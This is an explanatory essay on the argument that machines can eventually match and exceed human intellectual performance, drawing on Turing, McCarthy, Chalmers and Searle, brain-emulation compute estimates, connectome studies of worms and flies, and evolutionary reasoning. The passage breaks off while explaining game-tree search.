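# Whether machines can match and exceed human intellectual performance, and how confident one can be

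## The claim and the argument for it

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computer science that tries to make machines do what people do by thinking, such as proving theorems, diagnosing illnesses or writing programs. Its early researchers aimed for the human level, but the bolder claim that machines can in time do any intellectual work people do, and do it better, is almost as old as the field. The argument is that mechanisms carry out human thinking and computers can run mechanisms, so computers can do what human thinkers do. A mechanism here is a set of parts or steps that produces a result entirely by following fixed laws or rules. The claim is about intellectual performance, meaning the results a person or machine achieves on tasks that need thought, regardless of the inner experience behind them.

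### Three claims in one

The computer scientist John McCarthy (2004), who coined the term "artificial intelligence", asked in lecture slides whether AI would ever reach the human level and answered "Sure". He wrote that scientists had solved plenty of difficult problems before and that "there's nothing humans can do that humans can't make computers do". He added that we or our descendants will have smart robot servants. These statements combine three claims that need different evidence.

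The possibility claim is that a machine with human or greater intellectual performance could exist under the laws of nature. It would be true even if nobody ever worked out how to make one. The ability claim is that humans, with the tools they have or can make, are able to build such a machine. The forecast is that they will build it unless something stops them. A proof that brains do something no machine can do would refute all three. If brains turned out to be too complex for anyone to copy or replace, the ability claim and the forecast would be false, but the possibility claim would be unaffected. A lasting worldwide ban would refute none of them, since the forecast already makes an exception for it.

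In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) calls the events covered by that exception "defeaters". He defines a defeater narrowly, as anything that keeps intelligent systems from using a capacity they have to create further intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war, a lack of interest, or a deliberate effort to prevent the research. If the term covered anything that kept the machines from being built, the forecast would be trivially true. Chalmers concedes that the distinction is not always clear. A shortage of resources, for example, can look like bad luck that keeps people from using an ability, or like a sign that they never had it.

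### What "match", "exceed" and "eventually" mean

Chalmers distinguishes three levels of machine intelligence by comparison with humans. In his terms, AI is at least as intelligent as an average human, and AI+ is more intelligent than the most intelligent human. AI++, or superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. He uses present-day humans as the standard and counts a person with a computing implant as artificial, so that enhanced people do not raise it.

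The best humans perform far better than the average one. The average adult cannot practise law, so a machine that beats the average adult at law may still be useless to a client. Organisations can also do more than even the best expert. No single engineer could design an airliner, and a machine that outperformed every individual engineer might still do worse than the firm that employs them. "Human level" therefore means little until a writer says which humans. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is the usual name for a machine with roughly human-level performance over the whole range of intellectual tasks, so it is ambiguous in the same way, and researchers have no agreed test for it.

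Chalmers's levels also presuppose a single scale for people and machines. Such a scale works fairly well among people. McCarthy recalled in *Defining intelligence* (1983) that psychologists had tried for decades to separate human abilities from one another without success, and that one general factor, *g*, explained almost all the variation. Critics regard *g* as a statistical artefact. This pattern does not hold for machines. McCarthy observed in *What Is Artificial Intelligence?* (2007) that a child's ability to repeat a long string of digits correlates with other intellectual abilities, but that the same task is trivial for even a very limited computer. A high score on a test designed for people is therefore much less informative about a machine than about a person.

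One version of Chalmers's argument replaces the single scale of intelligence with particular capacities, such as programming ability, that can be compared between systems one at a time. Whether a gain in one capacity brings gains in others then becomes a question of fact. Most of the evidence about machines also concerns particular capacities. Researchers compare programs with one another, and often with people, on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. A benchmark measures performance on those tasks, and researchers have to establish separately how far the score carries over to other work.

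Exceeding human performance can mean doing better work or doing the same work faster. Chalmers does not count extra speed alone as extra intelligence. A program that drafted a solicitor's letters as well as the solicitor does, but in a second each, would match him in quality and exceed him in output. The extra output would matter, but by Chalmers's standard it would not make the program more intelligent.

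"Eventually" is the weakest word in the claim, because no delay can refute a prediction without a date. Chalmers stipulates that human-level AI will come within centuries and each later level within decades of the one before. This timetable is generous, but it could turn out false. McCarthy declined to give a date because most researchers thought the field still needed new fundamental ideas.

### Performance without understanding

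The best-known philosophical objection to AI is that a machine could match people in results and still understand nothing. John Searle (1980), in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, imagines himself locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing and a set of English rules for matching the symbols by their shapes. By following the rules, he answers Chinese questions in Chinese so well that nobody could tell his answers from a native speaker's. He still understands no Chinese, and he concludes that running a program can never by itself be enough for understanding. The most common reply, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument*, is that the whole system of man, rules and paper understands even though the man does not. The claim about performance does not depend on which side is right. Searle accepts that a system could have human capacities in some realm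 without any grasp of meaning, and he does not deny that machines can think, since "we are precisely such machines." His story does not support the performance claim either, because he assumes a program with faultless output and does not show that anyone could write it. Because the performance claim does not depend on understanding, Chalmers measures intelligence by outputs alone, and he remarks that systems with superintelligent outputs would transform the world whether or not they were conscious.

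### Where the claim came from

An algorithm is a list of exact steps that a person or device can follow without insight, as schoolchildren do in long division. In 1936 the mathematician Alan Turing described an imaginary device that reads and writes symbols on a tape, one at a time, and argued that such devices could carry out any definite method that a human being could. He then showed that one such device, the universal machine, can do the work of all the others if given a description of the device to imitate. It is a computer that can carry out any procedure that someone can write down step by step, given enough time and memory. Andrew Hodges explains in The Alan Turing Internet Scrapbook's *Computable Numbers and the Turing Machine, 1936* that machines past a fixed and limited degree of complexity need only more storage to do harder tasks, which is surprising because one would expect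 harder tasks to need more complicated machines.

Fourteen years later, Turing (1950) applied the idea to minds in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*. He found the question "Can machines think?" too vague to discuss and replaced it with a game. An interrogator exchanges messages with a person and a machine and tries to work out which is which. The messages are typed so that looks and voice don't matter, and the interrogator may ask for a sonnet, a sum or a chess move. McCarthy pointed out that the test can show that a machine is intelligent but not that it isn't, because an intelligent machine might know too little about people to imitate one.

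Turing hoped that machines would "eventually compete with men in all purely intellectual fields". He admitted that he had "no very convincing arguments of a positive nature", and he spent much of the paper answering objections. The most useful positive part is his estimate of the programming work required. He guessed that a machine would need no more than about a billion binary digits of storage to play the imitation game well. He wrote about a thousand digits of program a day, so some sixty people might finish the job in fifty years if none of their work was discarded. "Some more expeditious method seems desirable," he remarked, and proposed writing a program that simulated a child's mind and then teaching it. The experimenter would try different child programs and keep the ones that learned well. Turing expected the teacher to remain largely ignorant of what was going on inside the pupil.

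The field of artificial intelligence took its name from *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence* (McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues, 1955), a grant application for a two-month study by ten men at Dartmouth College in the summer of 1956. The study was to proceed from the conjecture that every feature of intelligence, including learning, can in principle be "so precisely described that a machine can be made to ...". McCarthy and his colleagues defined the AI problem as getting a machine to act in ways that people would call intelligent in a human (Nilsson, 2012, *John McCarthy*). Their proposed topics included networks of artificial neurons and self-improving machines. They suspected that the computers of the day were too slow and had too little memory to simulate many of the brain's higher functions, but they thought the main obstacle was that nobody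 knew how to write the programs.

The Dartmouth conjecture requires a precise description of each feature of intelligence, whereas Turing had deliberately allowed for machines that engineers build by experiment and cannot satisfactorily describe. For several decades most of the field sought such descriptions, and McCarthy became the clearest spokesman for this approach. He defined intelligence as "the computational part of the ability to achieve goals in the world", and held that it involves many mechanisms and is not a single thing that a machine either has or lacks. His 1983 list includes tree search (working through the possible sequences of moves), pattern matching, learning from experience, logical inference, and inference whose conclusions may have to be withdrawn. For example, a bird can presumably fly, until one learns that it is a penguin. Researchers had understood and programmed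 some of these mechanisms, but he thought others had yet to be discovered.

McCarthy concluded from this that where people outperform computers, or computers need vast amounts of calculation to keep up, the designers do not yet understand the mechanisms that the task requires. His standard examples were chess and Go. This rule is a good guide to research because programmers who follow it look for what is missing. But under the rule, every success counts as evidence for the claim and no failure can count against it, so the belief that the missing mechanisms exist, and that computers can run them, needs separate support.

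### The four premises

Set out in full, the argument has four premises:

1. Mechanisms produce intelligence.
2. A computer can carry out any such mechanism.
3. People can find the mechanisms, by understanding them or otherwise.
4. Nothing fixes the human level as the upper limit.

Premises 1 and 2 together imply the possibility claim for matching people. Premise 3 adds the ability claim, and premise 4 extends the argument from matching people to exceeding them. The forecast requires a further assumption, which Chalmers makes openly, that people who are able to do something will do it if they want to enough and circumstances are reasonably favourable.

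Chalmers supports premise 1 by appealing to biology. Every organ appears to be a system of law-governed parts, and he sees no sign that the brain is an exception. Anyone who rejects the premise would have to hold that something non-mechanical shapes what people do and that nobody could reproduce it artificially. Chalmers finds little evidence for this view, which is much stronger than the view that consciousness is not physical, with which he has some sympathy. He does not consider the matter entirely settled. Turing compared the search for a non-mechanical part of the mind to peeling an onion, though he did not offer the comparison as a proof. Each mechanical explanation of a mental function removes a skin, and we look for the real mind underneath, but there may be nothing inside the last skin.

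Premise 2 is stronger than Turing's 1936 result. That result shows that a universal machine can carry out any procedure that someone can write down in steps, but a brain is a physical object that changes continuously. To extend the result to brains, the argument needs the physical Church-Turing thesis, the conjecture that a computer can simulate any physical process as closely as one likes. Turing's own answer to the problem of continuity was that the simulation need not be exact. Suppose a machine working with continuous quantities gives slightly varying answers when asked for the value of π. A digital computer cannot predict each answer, but it can choose among 3.12, 3.13, 3.14 and so on with suitable probabilities, and an interrogator would find it very hard to tell the two apart. Chalmers adds that if brains do exploit some process that no digital computer can reproduce, engineers might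 still build an artificial device that exploits it. Premise 2 would then be false, but the conclusion would hold for machines of another kind.

Premise 3 depends heavily on the words "or otherwise", because today's leading AI systems did not come from the kind of description the Dartmouth group had in mind. A neural network is a program made of many simple, connected units. Each unit takes in numbers from other units, multiplies them by adjustable weights, adds them up and passes on a result. The weights determine what the network does. Training adjusts them automatically until the program's outputs improve, as measured by examples or rewards. Nobody has to write the weights by hand or know what any of them stands for.

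A large language model is a neural network whose training begins with predicting the next word, or piece of a word, in an enormous body of text. Developers usually train it further with examples and rewards for good answers, until it can hold a conversation, write programs or work through a problem. The result is closer to Turing's child machine than to anything a programmer could have described in advance. So premise 3 can be true even if the Dartmouth conjecture, taken strictly, is not. The mechanisms also do not have to be the same as the brain's. McCarthy thought researchers were free to use methods that nobody has observed in people, and because the claim is about results, any mechanism that produces them is enough.

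On Chalmers's analysis, an opponent of premise 4 has two main options. They can argue that human beings are already at a peak of intelligence, or at least at a point from which there is no easy path to a higher level, or that humans can create intelligence equal to their own but no greater. Chalmers finds neither very plausible in advance, though he does not rule them out. Premise 4 rules out only a limit exactly at the human level, and is compatible with a limit slightly above it. It also does not imply that the method that first reaches the human level will go further. Chalmers's example is brain emulation, a computer simulation of a brain detailed enough to reproduce its behaviour. Beyond a certain point, making the emulation more accurate does not make it more intelligent, so to get past the human level its builders would have to modify it or use another method.

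## The brain and its evolution as evidence that intelligence can be built

The human brain is the only system that certainly has human-level intelligence, so it is the natural test of the first two premises, that mechanisms produce intelligence and that a computer can carry out those mechanisms. Two arguments start from the brain. One is that engineers could copy it. The other is that natural selection made it without any foresight, so people, who have some, should be able to make something that performs as well.

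### The emulation argument

Chalmers breaks the first argument into three steps: the brain is a machine made of law-governed parts; people will at some point have the capacity to emulate this machine; and if they do emulate it, the result will be a system at least as intelligent as an average human. The third step is close to true by definition, since an emulation reproduces the original's behaviour. An emulated accountant, for example, would do the accounts about as well as the original.

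The first step applies premise 1 to the brain, and some firm opponents of AGI accept it. Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith argue that AGI is impossible, yet they describe their position as a strict materialism in *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026). They dispute the second step, arguing that nobody can obtain an adequate model of a brain.

Chalmers derives the second step from two claims. The first claim is that a computer can simulate the brain's smallest physical processes as closely as one likes. This is the physical Church-Turing thesis, or at least the part of it that concerns brains. The second claim is that simulating those processes closely enough emulates the machine they make up, which is hard to deny if what the brain does depends on what its parts do. The argument needs particle-level simulation only to guarantee that some level of detail is sufficient. Nobody plans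 to simulate a brain particle by particle, and neuroscientists hope that a far coarser level will do.

### What is proved and what is conjectured

The original Church-Turing thesis, which Turing and the logician Alonzo Church reached independently, holds that a Turing machine can compute any function that an idealised person could compute by mechanically following rules. Nobody can prove this, because "mechanically following rules" is an informal idea. But mathematicians have proved that Church's definition of a computable function, Turing's and several later ones pick out exactly the same functions, which is good evidence that the definitions capture something real. Neither the thesis nor this proof concerns physics. The original thesis therefore leaves open whether a computer can simulate a physical process such as a thunderstorm, which does not follow a procedure.

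In 1985 the physicist David Deutsch proposed a principle that does cover thunderstorms. As Landgrebe and Smith report it, a universal computing machine operating by finite means can perfectly simulate every finitely realisable physical system. Deutsch showed that ordinary Turing machines cannot meet this standard for quantum systems, and he described a universal quantum computer that can. On this reasoning, there is no barrier in principle to simulating a brain, because the brain is a finite physical system. In quantum mechanics, the state of a closed system changes over a time *t* according to the operator U(t) = e^(−iHt/ħ), where H (the Hamiltonian) encodes the system's energy and internal forces, and ħ is a constant of nature. A universal quantum computer can reproduce this change to any desired precision.

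Landgrebe and Smith correctly point out that Deutsch's principle is a conjecture about physics, not a theorem. It would be false if nature contained even one process that no computer could approximate, such as the one the physicist Roger Penrose suspects is at work in the brain. Physicists have not found such a process. The emulation argument also needs much less than Deutsch's principle. It requires only that computers can simulate the processes that affect a person's behaviour, to the precision that matters for that behaviour.

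Quantum effects in the brain, if they obeyed ordinary quantum mechanics, would make a simulation harder but not impossible. A conventional computer that simulates *n* interacting two-state particles may have to keep track of 2ⁿ numbers, which is about 10¹⁵ for fifty particles and doubles with each further particle. A quantum computer avoids most of this work. So if thinking depended on delicate quantum states spread over many particles, engineers might need a quantum computer to emulate a brain, but premise 2 would still hold. Overturning it would require new physics of the kind Penrose proposes.

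Another objection is that the brain works with continuous quantities. The voltage across a neuron's membrane can take any value within a range, while a digital computer has to round it. In a system as complex as the brain, small rounding errors could grow until the simulated neurons fired at quite different times from the real ones. But two runs of the same brain would also diverge, because heat jostles its molecules and synapses release their chemical messengers partly at random. Turing's reply about the machine that gives varying answers for π therefore applies to the brain as well, so an emulation has to do only what the person might well have done. Any ability that survives the brain's own noise will also survive rounding errors smaller than that noise. Mathematicians can define idealised analogue machines that are more powerful than Turing's because they store numbers with infinitely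 many exact digits, but the brain is too warm and noisy to keep such digits intact.

### How much computation a brain performs

A simulation that is possible in principle may still need more computing power than anyone has. How much it needs depends on what neurons do. A neuron receives signals from other neurons and fires a brief electrical pulse, called a spike, when its voltage crosses a threshold. The spike travels to the neuron's synapses, the junctions where it passes signals on.

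A rough estimate of the human brain's computation multiplies the number of synapses by the rate at which spikes reach them and by the number of operations (additions or multiplications) needed to handle each spike. The largest densely mapped piece of mouse brain, a cubic millimetre of visual cortex, contains about 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses, or about 4,400 synapses per neuron (Zanichelli, Schons et al., *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, 2025). A human brain has slightly under 10¹¹ neurons, so at the same ratio it would have about 4 × 10¹⁴ synapses. If the average neuron fires once a second and each spike reaching a synapse takes between one and a hundred operations, the total is between 4 × 10¹⁴ and 4 × 10¹⁶ operations per second. None of these inputs is firm. Firing rates alone vary enormously. In young zebrafish, some neurons are almost silent at rest, while others fire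 bursts of forty or fifty spikes a second.

Other estimates start from the computation needed to simulate one neuron, which depends heavily on how much of the neuron's biology the model includes. *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2012) quotes figures from a 2008 roadmap for brain emulation by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom. The last column below shows those figures multiplied by 10¹¹ neurons.

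| What the model represents | Operations per second for one neuron | Operations per second for a human brain |
|---|---|---|
| Groups of neurons treated as units | 1 to 10 | 10¹¹ to 10¹² |
| Very simple individual neurons | 1,000 | 10¹⁴ |
| Neurons with realistic electrical behaviour | 1.2 million | about 10¹⁷ |
| Neurons divided into many compartments | about 10⁹ to 10¹⁰ | about 10²⁰ to 10²¹ |

The estimates in the table span ten orders of magnitude, nearly all because we don't know which details matter. Published figures disagree even at the same level of detail. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate 300,000 to 4 million operations per second for a mouse neuron, using models that treat the cell as either a single point or five compartments. Their low figure is three hundred times the 2008 figure for a very simple neuron.

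El Capitan, a supercomputer at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, performs about 1.8 × 10¹⁸ operations per second on the standard supercomputer test. That is more than enough for the first three rows of the table, but the last row requires between fifty and several hundred times more. Memory is a tighter constraint than arithmetic. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that simulating a mouse brain takes about 10¹⁴ operations per second, which a single Blackwell Ultra (a recent Nvidia chip for AI work) can supply. But the simulation also needs one to two terabytes of memory, and the chip has 0.288. At the same 15 to 30 kilobytes per neuron, a human brain would fill the memory of between 5,000 and 10,000 such chips. AI companies run clusters with well over a hundred thousand chips, so the equipment exists, although the speed at which chips can exchange data might still limit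 the simulation. Research groups have run simulations of nearly human size on large clusters, using highly simplified neurons. Because nobody has a wiring diagram of a human brain, these simulations tested the hardware and did not reproduce any particular person's brain.

Computing power is therefore probably not the obstacle, unless the finest details of the brain turn out to matter. These figures all estimate the computation needed to copy a brain. A machine built on different principles might reach the same performance with much less computation, or it might need more, and we cannot determine which by counting synapses.

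### How far emulation has got

Zanichelli and colleagues reserve "emulation" for a model that produces the right outputs through the same internal causes as the original. Their example of a model that falls short is a language model trained on a person's diary. It might imitate the writer's style very well, but if asked about a childhood memory the diary never mentions, it would probably make one up. An emulation would either have the memory or report that it was missing. By this standard, nobody has emulated any animal. Attempts have gone furthest in animals with very small nervous systems.

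The roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans* is a millimetre long and has about 300 neurons. In 1986, after fifteen years of tracing neurons by hand through electron-microscope images, biologists published its connectome, a map of which neurons connect to which, pieced together from several animals. Researchers now have about ten more connectomes from individual worms, and an ordinary home computer can simulate the whole nervous system. Yet the models still reproduce very little of the worm's behaviour. OpenWorm, a volunteer project that began in 2011, produced a virtual worm that crawls, though for years signals passed only from its simulated neurons to its body. In BAAIWorm, from 2024, signals also pass from the body to the neurons. It models 136 of the neurons in fine detail, connects them to a body with 96 muscles, and reproduces the zigzag path that a real worm takes towards an attractive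 chemical. Real worms also learn which smells go with food, search for mates and sleep, and no simulation covers that whole range.

The best evidence for sceptics of emulation is that biologists have had a complete wiring diagram of the worm for forty years and still have no complete simulation of it. The reasons for the delay are fairly well understood. A connectome records where the synapses are, but as the neuroscientist Patrick Mineault (2026) explains in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, it omits the strength of each synapse, the delay in passing a signal across it, and the electrical properties of each cell. Some neurons also release chemicals that act on cells they do not touch. This is why signals often travelled differently from what the wiring predicted when researchers used light to activate worm neurons one at a time and recorded the effects on others, for more than 23,000 pairs.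 The worm's genome encodes over 300 neuropeptides, one class of signalling molecule, and as of the 2025 report no worm simulation included them. To fill such gaps, biologists have to record and disturb neurons in living animals. They have been able to switch worm neurons on with light only since 2005, and they have never recorded more than about half of the worm's neurons at once. The field is also small, with fewer than 500 people worldwide working directly on brain emulation, according to an estimate by Zanichelli and colleagues.

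The fruit fly is a more encouraging case. In October 2024, FlyWire, an international consortium, published a connectome of an adult female's brain, with 139,255 neurons and over 50 million synapses. In September 2026, a team from the Janelia research campus and Google published one of a male's brain and nerve cord, the fly's counterpart of a spinal cord. Live Science's *New map of a male fly central nervous system* reports that the map contains 166,000 neurons, and Google Research's *A connectomics milestone* describes it as the largest brain map to date.

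The most informative experiment so far used the female brain and a deliberately crude model. Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, simulated 127,400 neurons and gave them all the same properties. Each neuron adds up its incoming signals, loses some of the charge over time, and fires when it reaches a threshold. The strength of each connection came from the number of synapses in the map, and whether it excites or inhibits came from a prediction of the chemical the neuron releases. The researchers adjusted only one number, the effect of a single synapse. When they switched on the model's sugar-sensing neurons, the signal spread through the brain and reached a motor neuron that lifts the proboscis, or feeding tube, just as in a hungry fly. This happened in every run, but in only one run out of a hundred when they shuffled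 the connection strengths at random, so the result depended on the real wiring.

Shiu and colleagues then tested the model against living flies. They activated 106 types of neuron one by one, both in the model and, using light, in the animals, and checked whether the proboscis extended. The model predicted extension for 11 types, and 10 of those did cause it. Of the 95 types for which it predicted no extension, 4 caused it anyway. They report an accuracy of over 90 per cent, but answering "no" every time would have been right in 87 per cent of cases. The 10 correct positive predictions out of 11 are much stronger evidence for the model. The errors suggest gaps in it. One cell type that the model wrongly treated as unimportant appears to work through neuropeptides. Another inhibits its neighbours, which had no effect in the model because its neurons are already silent at rest.

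Putting such a brain into a body has attracted far more attention but yielded weaker evidence. Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) describes a demonstration in which a simulated fly walks towards food, stops to clean dust off its antennae, and eats. The brain is essentially the model of Shiu and colleagues, and it exchanges information with the body every 15 milliseconds. But separate controllers, which the developers had trained to imitate walking flies, work out how to move the six legs. A handful of the brain's output neurons steer these controllers through settings that the team chose by hand, whereas a real fly has over a thousand neurons that carry commands down from the brain. The company acknowledges all this and says that the fly's visual system is currently mostly decorative.

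*The digital sphinx* (Tuthill, 2026) shows that a simulated animal can walk realistically even when its brain is modelled on a different animal's. Tuthill and his colleagues fed sensory signals from a simulated fly's body into the connectome of a roundworm, which has no legs, and trained an artificial neural network to translate the worm's motor signals into leg movements. The simulated body walked very much like a fly because the trained network supplied whatever the worm's brain lacked. Anyone judging the model by behaviour alone would have passed it. That would be enough for the performance claim, which concerns only results, but it means that a walking virtual fly is no evidence that copying a brain's wiring reproduces what the brain does.

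Evidence of that kind has to come from inside the model. At a neuroscience conference in November 2026, a Janelia team presented a virtual fly in which each of the 96 leg muscles is connected to the motor neurons that contract it, and thousands of bristles and other sensors are connected to the neurons that carry their signals. According to the Chinese news report *科学家利用大脑图谱预测虚拟果蝇运动* (许, 2026), when the researchers prompted this fly to walk left or right, a group of neurons running from the brain to the nerve cord became active in a pattern similar to that of living flies making the same movements. Activating those neurons artificially made the walking fly turn. The model still relies on machine learning to fill in what the map omits, but a worm's brain attached to a fly's body would have no such neurons to compare with those of a living fly.

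Work on larger brains has barely passed the mapping stage. A zebrafish larva has about 100,000 neurons and is transparent, so microscopes can record activity in about 80 per cent of its brain while it is alive. Several groups have imaged whole larval brains finely enough to see synapses, and Zanichelli and colleagues report that the traced neurons are being checked. Models of the larva cover single circuits. One predicts the neural activity that holds the eyes in position, and another, which includes a body, reproduces how the fish swims along with a moving scene. In the mouse, researchers have mapped a cubic millimetre of cortex, about 0.2 per cent of the brain. They have also simulated patches of cortex, using algorithms to guess most of the wiring, but no simulated mouse brain controls a mouse's body. The largest mapped sample of human brain is also about a cubic millimetre, and researchers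 had fully checked 104 of its roughly 16,000 neurons.

The cost of mapping has fallen from an estimated $16,500 per neuron for the first worm to about $100 for recent zebrafish work. At that price, mapping a human brain would cost close to ten trillion dollars, and storing the images would take over two billion terabytes. These are financial and engineering obstacles, and automated tracing is reducing them. Recording the activity of every neuron in a living mammalian brain, however, may run into physical limits. Emulating a mammal's brain will therefore probably require researchers to learn from worms, flies and fish how to infer what a neuron does from its structure and chemistry. Nobody yet knows whether such inference can work well enough.

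The fly results support premise 2 for some circuits, and do so more strongly than general arguments from physics can, because a simple program with the right wiring did what the biological circuit does. But they do not come close to showing that people can copy a human mind. If brain emulation were the only way to build machine intelligence, the ability claim would rest mainly on extrapolation.

### The argument from evolution

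Chalmers's second argument, which does not depend on copying a brain, has two premises: evolution produced human-level intelligence, and if evolution could do that, people can too, probably before long. No understanding guided evolution; variations that happened to leave more descendants were kept. Both premises specify that evolution worked "mechanically and nonmiraculously", to block the reply that it may have had supernatural help or extraordinary luck. Anyone who rejects the argument must then say which part of the history was not mechanical or was a near-miracle. The roboticist Hans Moravec compared the case to flight: birds, bats and insects showed that heavier-than-air flying machines were possible long before anyone built one.

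Human intelligence exists, and an ordinary physical process assembled it. This supports the possibility claim about as well as any argument of this kind could. The ability claim is harder to support because it depends on how difficult the task is for engineers. Shulman and Bostrom distinguish two arguments for it. One infers from the success of blind evolution that the problem cannot be extremely hard, and concludes that engineers will solve it by some method. The other proposes rerunning evolution on a computer. Both assume that the evolution of human intelligence was not itself wildly improbable.

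### Could our evolution have been a fluke?

That assumption is open to doubt because we can check it only from a planet where intelligence evolved. Shulman and Bostrom compare two possibilities. In one, a smooth path of small improvements leads from the simplest nervous systems to human brains, and most planets with life end up with intelligent species. In the other, workable designs are so rare that only one planet in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ with life ever produces such a species. In both cases, all observers will find that evolution produced intelligence on their planet, because there are no observers on the planets where it failed. We therefore seem unable to learn anything about the odds from our own existence. This is an observation selection effect, in which the conditions needed to make an observation restrict what the observer can find.

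Philosophers disagree about how to reason in such cases. For example, suppose a fair coin determines how many people exist, with ten for heads and a thousand for tails. Each person is in a numbered room, and you learn that yours is one of the first ten. What is the chance that the coin landed heads?

Under the self-sampling assumption, you reason as though you were a random pick from all the observers who actually exist. Before you see your room number, heads and tails are equally likely. You then learn that you are in one of the first ten rooms, which was certain if the coin fell heads but had a one in a hundred chance if it fell tails, so the probability of heads rises to 100/101. The self-indication assumption adds that your existence is evidence that there are many observers. You therefore start out thinking tails is a hundred times as likely as heads, because it creates a hundred times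 as many people. Learning your room number cancels that advantage, and you end at even odds.

The two rules lead to very different conclusions about how easily intelligence evolves. Under self-indication, the hypothesis that it evolves easily starts with an advantage of 10¹⁰⁰⁰ to one, because it implies that many more planets have observers like us. Hardly any evidence could overcome that advantage, so the evolutionary argument would be secure. But the rule has awkward consequences elsewhere. Anyone who gives even a tiny probability to an infinite universe with infinitely many observers like us would have to become certain of it. It is also suspicious that the rule can settle a biological question with almost no biological evidence. Under self-sampling, if the observers in question are evolved intelligent beings, all of them live on planets where intelligence evolved, whether that was easy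 or hard. The mere fact that we evolved is therefore no help, and one has to look for other evidence.

To judge how much luck the evolution of intelligence required, Shulman and Bostrom look at abilities that evolved more than once. The selection effect guarantees only that everything necessary for us happened at least once among our ancestors, not that anything similar happened in other branches of the tree of life. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses lived at least 560 million years ago and was a tiny wormlike animal with an extremely primitive nervous system. Octopuses later evolved large nervous systems, memory and tool use. Crows and ravens, whose lineage separated from ours about 300 million years ago, make tools from sticks and leaves. A captive crow named Betty bent a straight wire into a hook, without training, to lift a bucket of food out of a tube. Elephants, whose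 lineage separated from ours about 100 million years ago, use tools and show a sense of number. If complex learning had required extraordinary luck, we should not expect to find it in several lineages we do not descend from.

This evidence covers only the evolution from early nervous systems to clever animals. All of these lineages inherited neurons from a common ancestor, and Shulman and Bostrom note that neurons might depend on some design that was extraordinarily hard to find. The fly model gives a reason to doubt this, at least for simple behaviour, because Shiu and colleagues used it to predict how a feeding circuit works, with neurons that a few lines of code can describe. Octopuses and crows also don't show that the final step to human intelligence was easy. Their brains might work in ways that do not scale up, much as old chess programs beat people at chess but could not be extended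 to anything else. Human-level intelligence has appeared only once on Earth, but this is weaker evidence of difficulty than it seems, because the first species to reach that level tends to take over the planet and leave little room for a second.

The timing of evolution gives some evidence about how hard the last stage, from ape to human, was. The physicist Brandon Carter modelled the history of intelligent life as a series of "hard steps", each of which would normally take longer than a planet remains habitable. In this model the chance of completing *n* such steps by time *t* is proportional to *t*ⁿ. So among planets that complete all the steps in time, the proportion that finish within the first 80 per cent of the available time is 0.8ⁿ. Intelligent life took about 4.5 billion years to appear on Earth, which has perhaps 1.1 billion habitable years left, so we arrived at about the 80 per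 cent mark. The proportion of successful planets that finish this early is 21 per cent with seven hard steps, about 1 per cent with twenty, and negligible with a hundred. There were therefore probably only a few hard steps, and it is unlikely that more than one fell within the six million years since our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees.

The model limits the number of hard steps but not how hard each one was. Two or three steps could have been improbable enough to make us alone in the galaxy. Carter himself concluded that intelligent life is rare. He reasoned that if it usually evolved in much less time than planets have, we should have expected to appear earlier, and that there is no reason for the typical time to match the lifetime of a star. If the improbable steps were the origin of life or of complex cells, computer scientists do not have to repeat them. For AI, the relevant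 difficulty is getting from simple nervous systems to human ones. The repeated evolution of clever animals and the short time since the chimpanzee split are both evidence against this being extremely hard. They make the evolutionary argument credible, though still some way from proven.

### The cost of running evolution again

If natural selection could find human intelligence, a large enough computer running the same kind of search should find it too. To estimate how large, Shulman and Bostrom count only animals with nervous systems, because they think engineers can skip the evolution of cells and metabolism. The world contains about 10¹⁹ insects. If each has 10⁵ neurons, as a fruit fly does, that makes 10²⁴ neurons, and multiplying by ten allows for all other animals. To simulate 10²⁵ neurons through a billion years of evolution within a year, a computer would need between 10³¹ and 10⁴⁴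 operations per second, depending on how detailed the simulated neurons are. The upper figure follows from the most detailed neuron models, but 10³¹ seems too low, since even the least demanding model they cite, at one operation per neuron per second, gives 10³⁴.

El Capitan would fall short of the published estimates of the computation needed to simulate evolution by a factor of between 10¹³ and 10²⁶, and Shulman and Bostrom calculated in 2012 that another century of progress at the usual pace would not close the gap. A deliberate search could need far less computation. Evolution was not directed at intelligence, and much of the selection was for other traits, such as resistance to parasites. Mutations that had always been lethal also kept recurring. Engineers could select for intelligence directly, test candidates on short abstract problems, and avoid simulating whole lifetimes. Shulman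 and Bostrom could not say whether this would save 5, 10 or 25 powers of ten, and doubted that it would be enough.

Simply rerunning evolution is therefore impractical, so the case depends on the more general argument that engineers should be able to solve a problem that blind search could solve. Shulman and Bostrom observe that this argument needs separate evidence that engineers are good at finding such designs, and that evolution cannot provide it. That evidence has to come from what people have managed to build.

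## Mechanisms that were understood first and then programmed

From the 1950s to the 1980s, most AI researchers pursued premise 3 as the Dartmouth proposal had stated it. They picked something people do when they think, worked out exact steps for it, and wrote the steps as a program. Board games and formal logic suited this method because their rules are exact and anyone can check the result.

### Looking ahead in a game

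A chess player weighing a move considers the opponent's possible replies, the answers to those replies, and so on. These possibilities form a game tree, which branches at every position into the moves available there. In 1950 the mathematician Claude Shannon proposed that a program could choose its moves by a procedure called minimax. The program looks a fixed number of moves ahead and scores each final position, for instance by counting pieces. It then works backwards, as McCarthy explains in *Artificial Intelligence and Natural Intelligence* (1971). Each earlier position gets the highest score among the positions that can follow it if it is the program's turn, and the lowest if it is the opponent's, because the opponent will choose whatever is worst for the program.

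Game trees grow very fast. McCarthy (1978), in *Artificial Intelligence*, describes a program by a chess master that considered the seven most plausible moves, seven replies to each, and so on to a depth of four moves, which produced 7 × 7 × 7 × 7 = 2,401 final positions. The program examined most of them unnecessarily. Suppose White has found that one move leads to an even game, and then finds that one of Black's replies to a second move wins a knight. The second move is worse than the first, so White can reject it without examining Black's six other replies.

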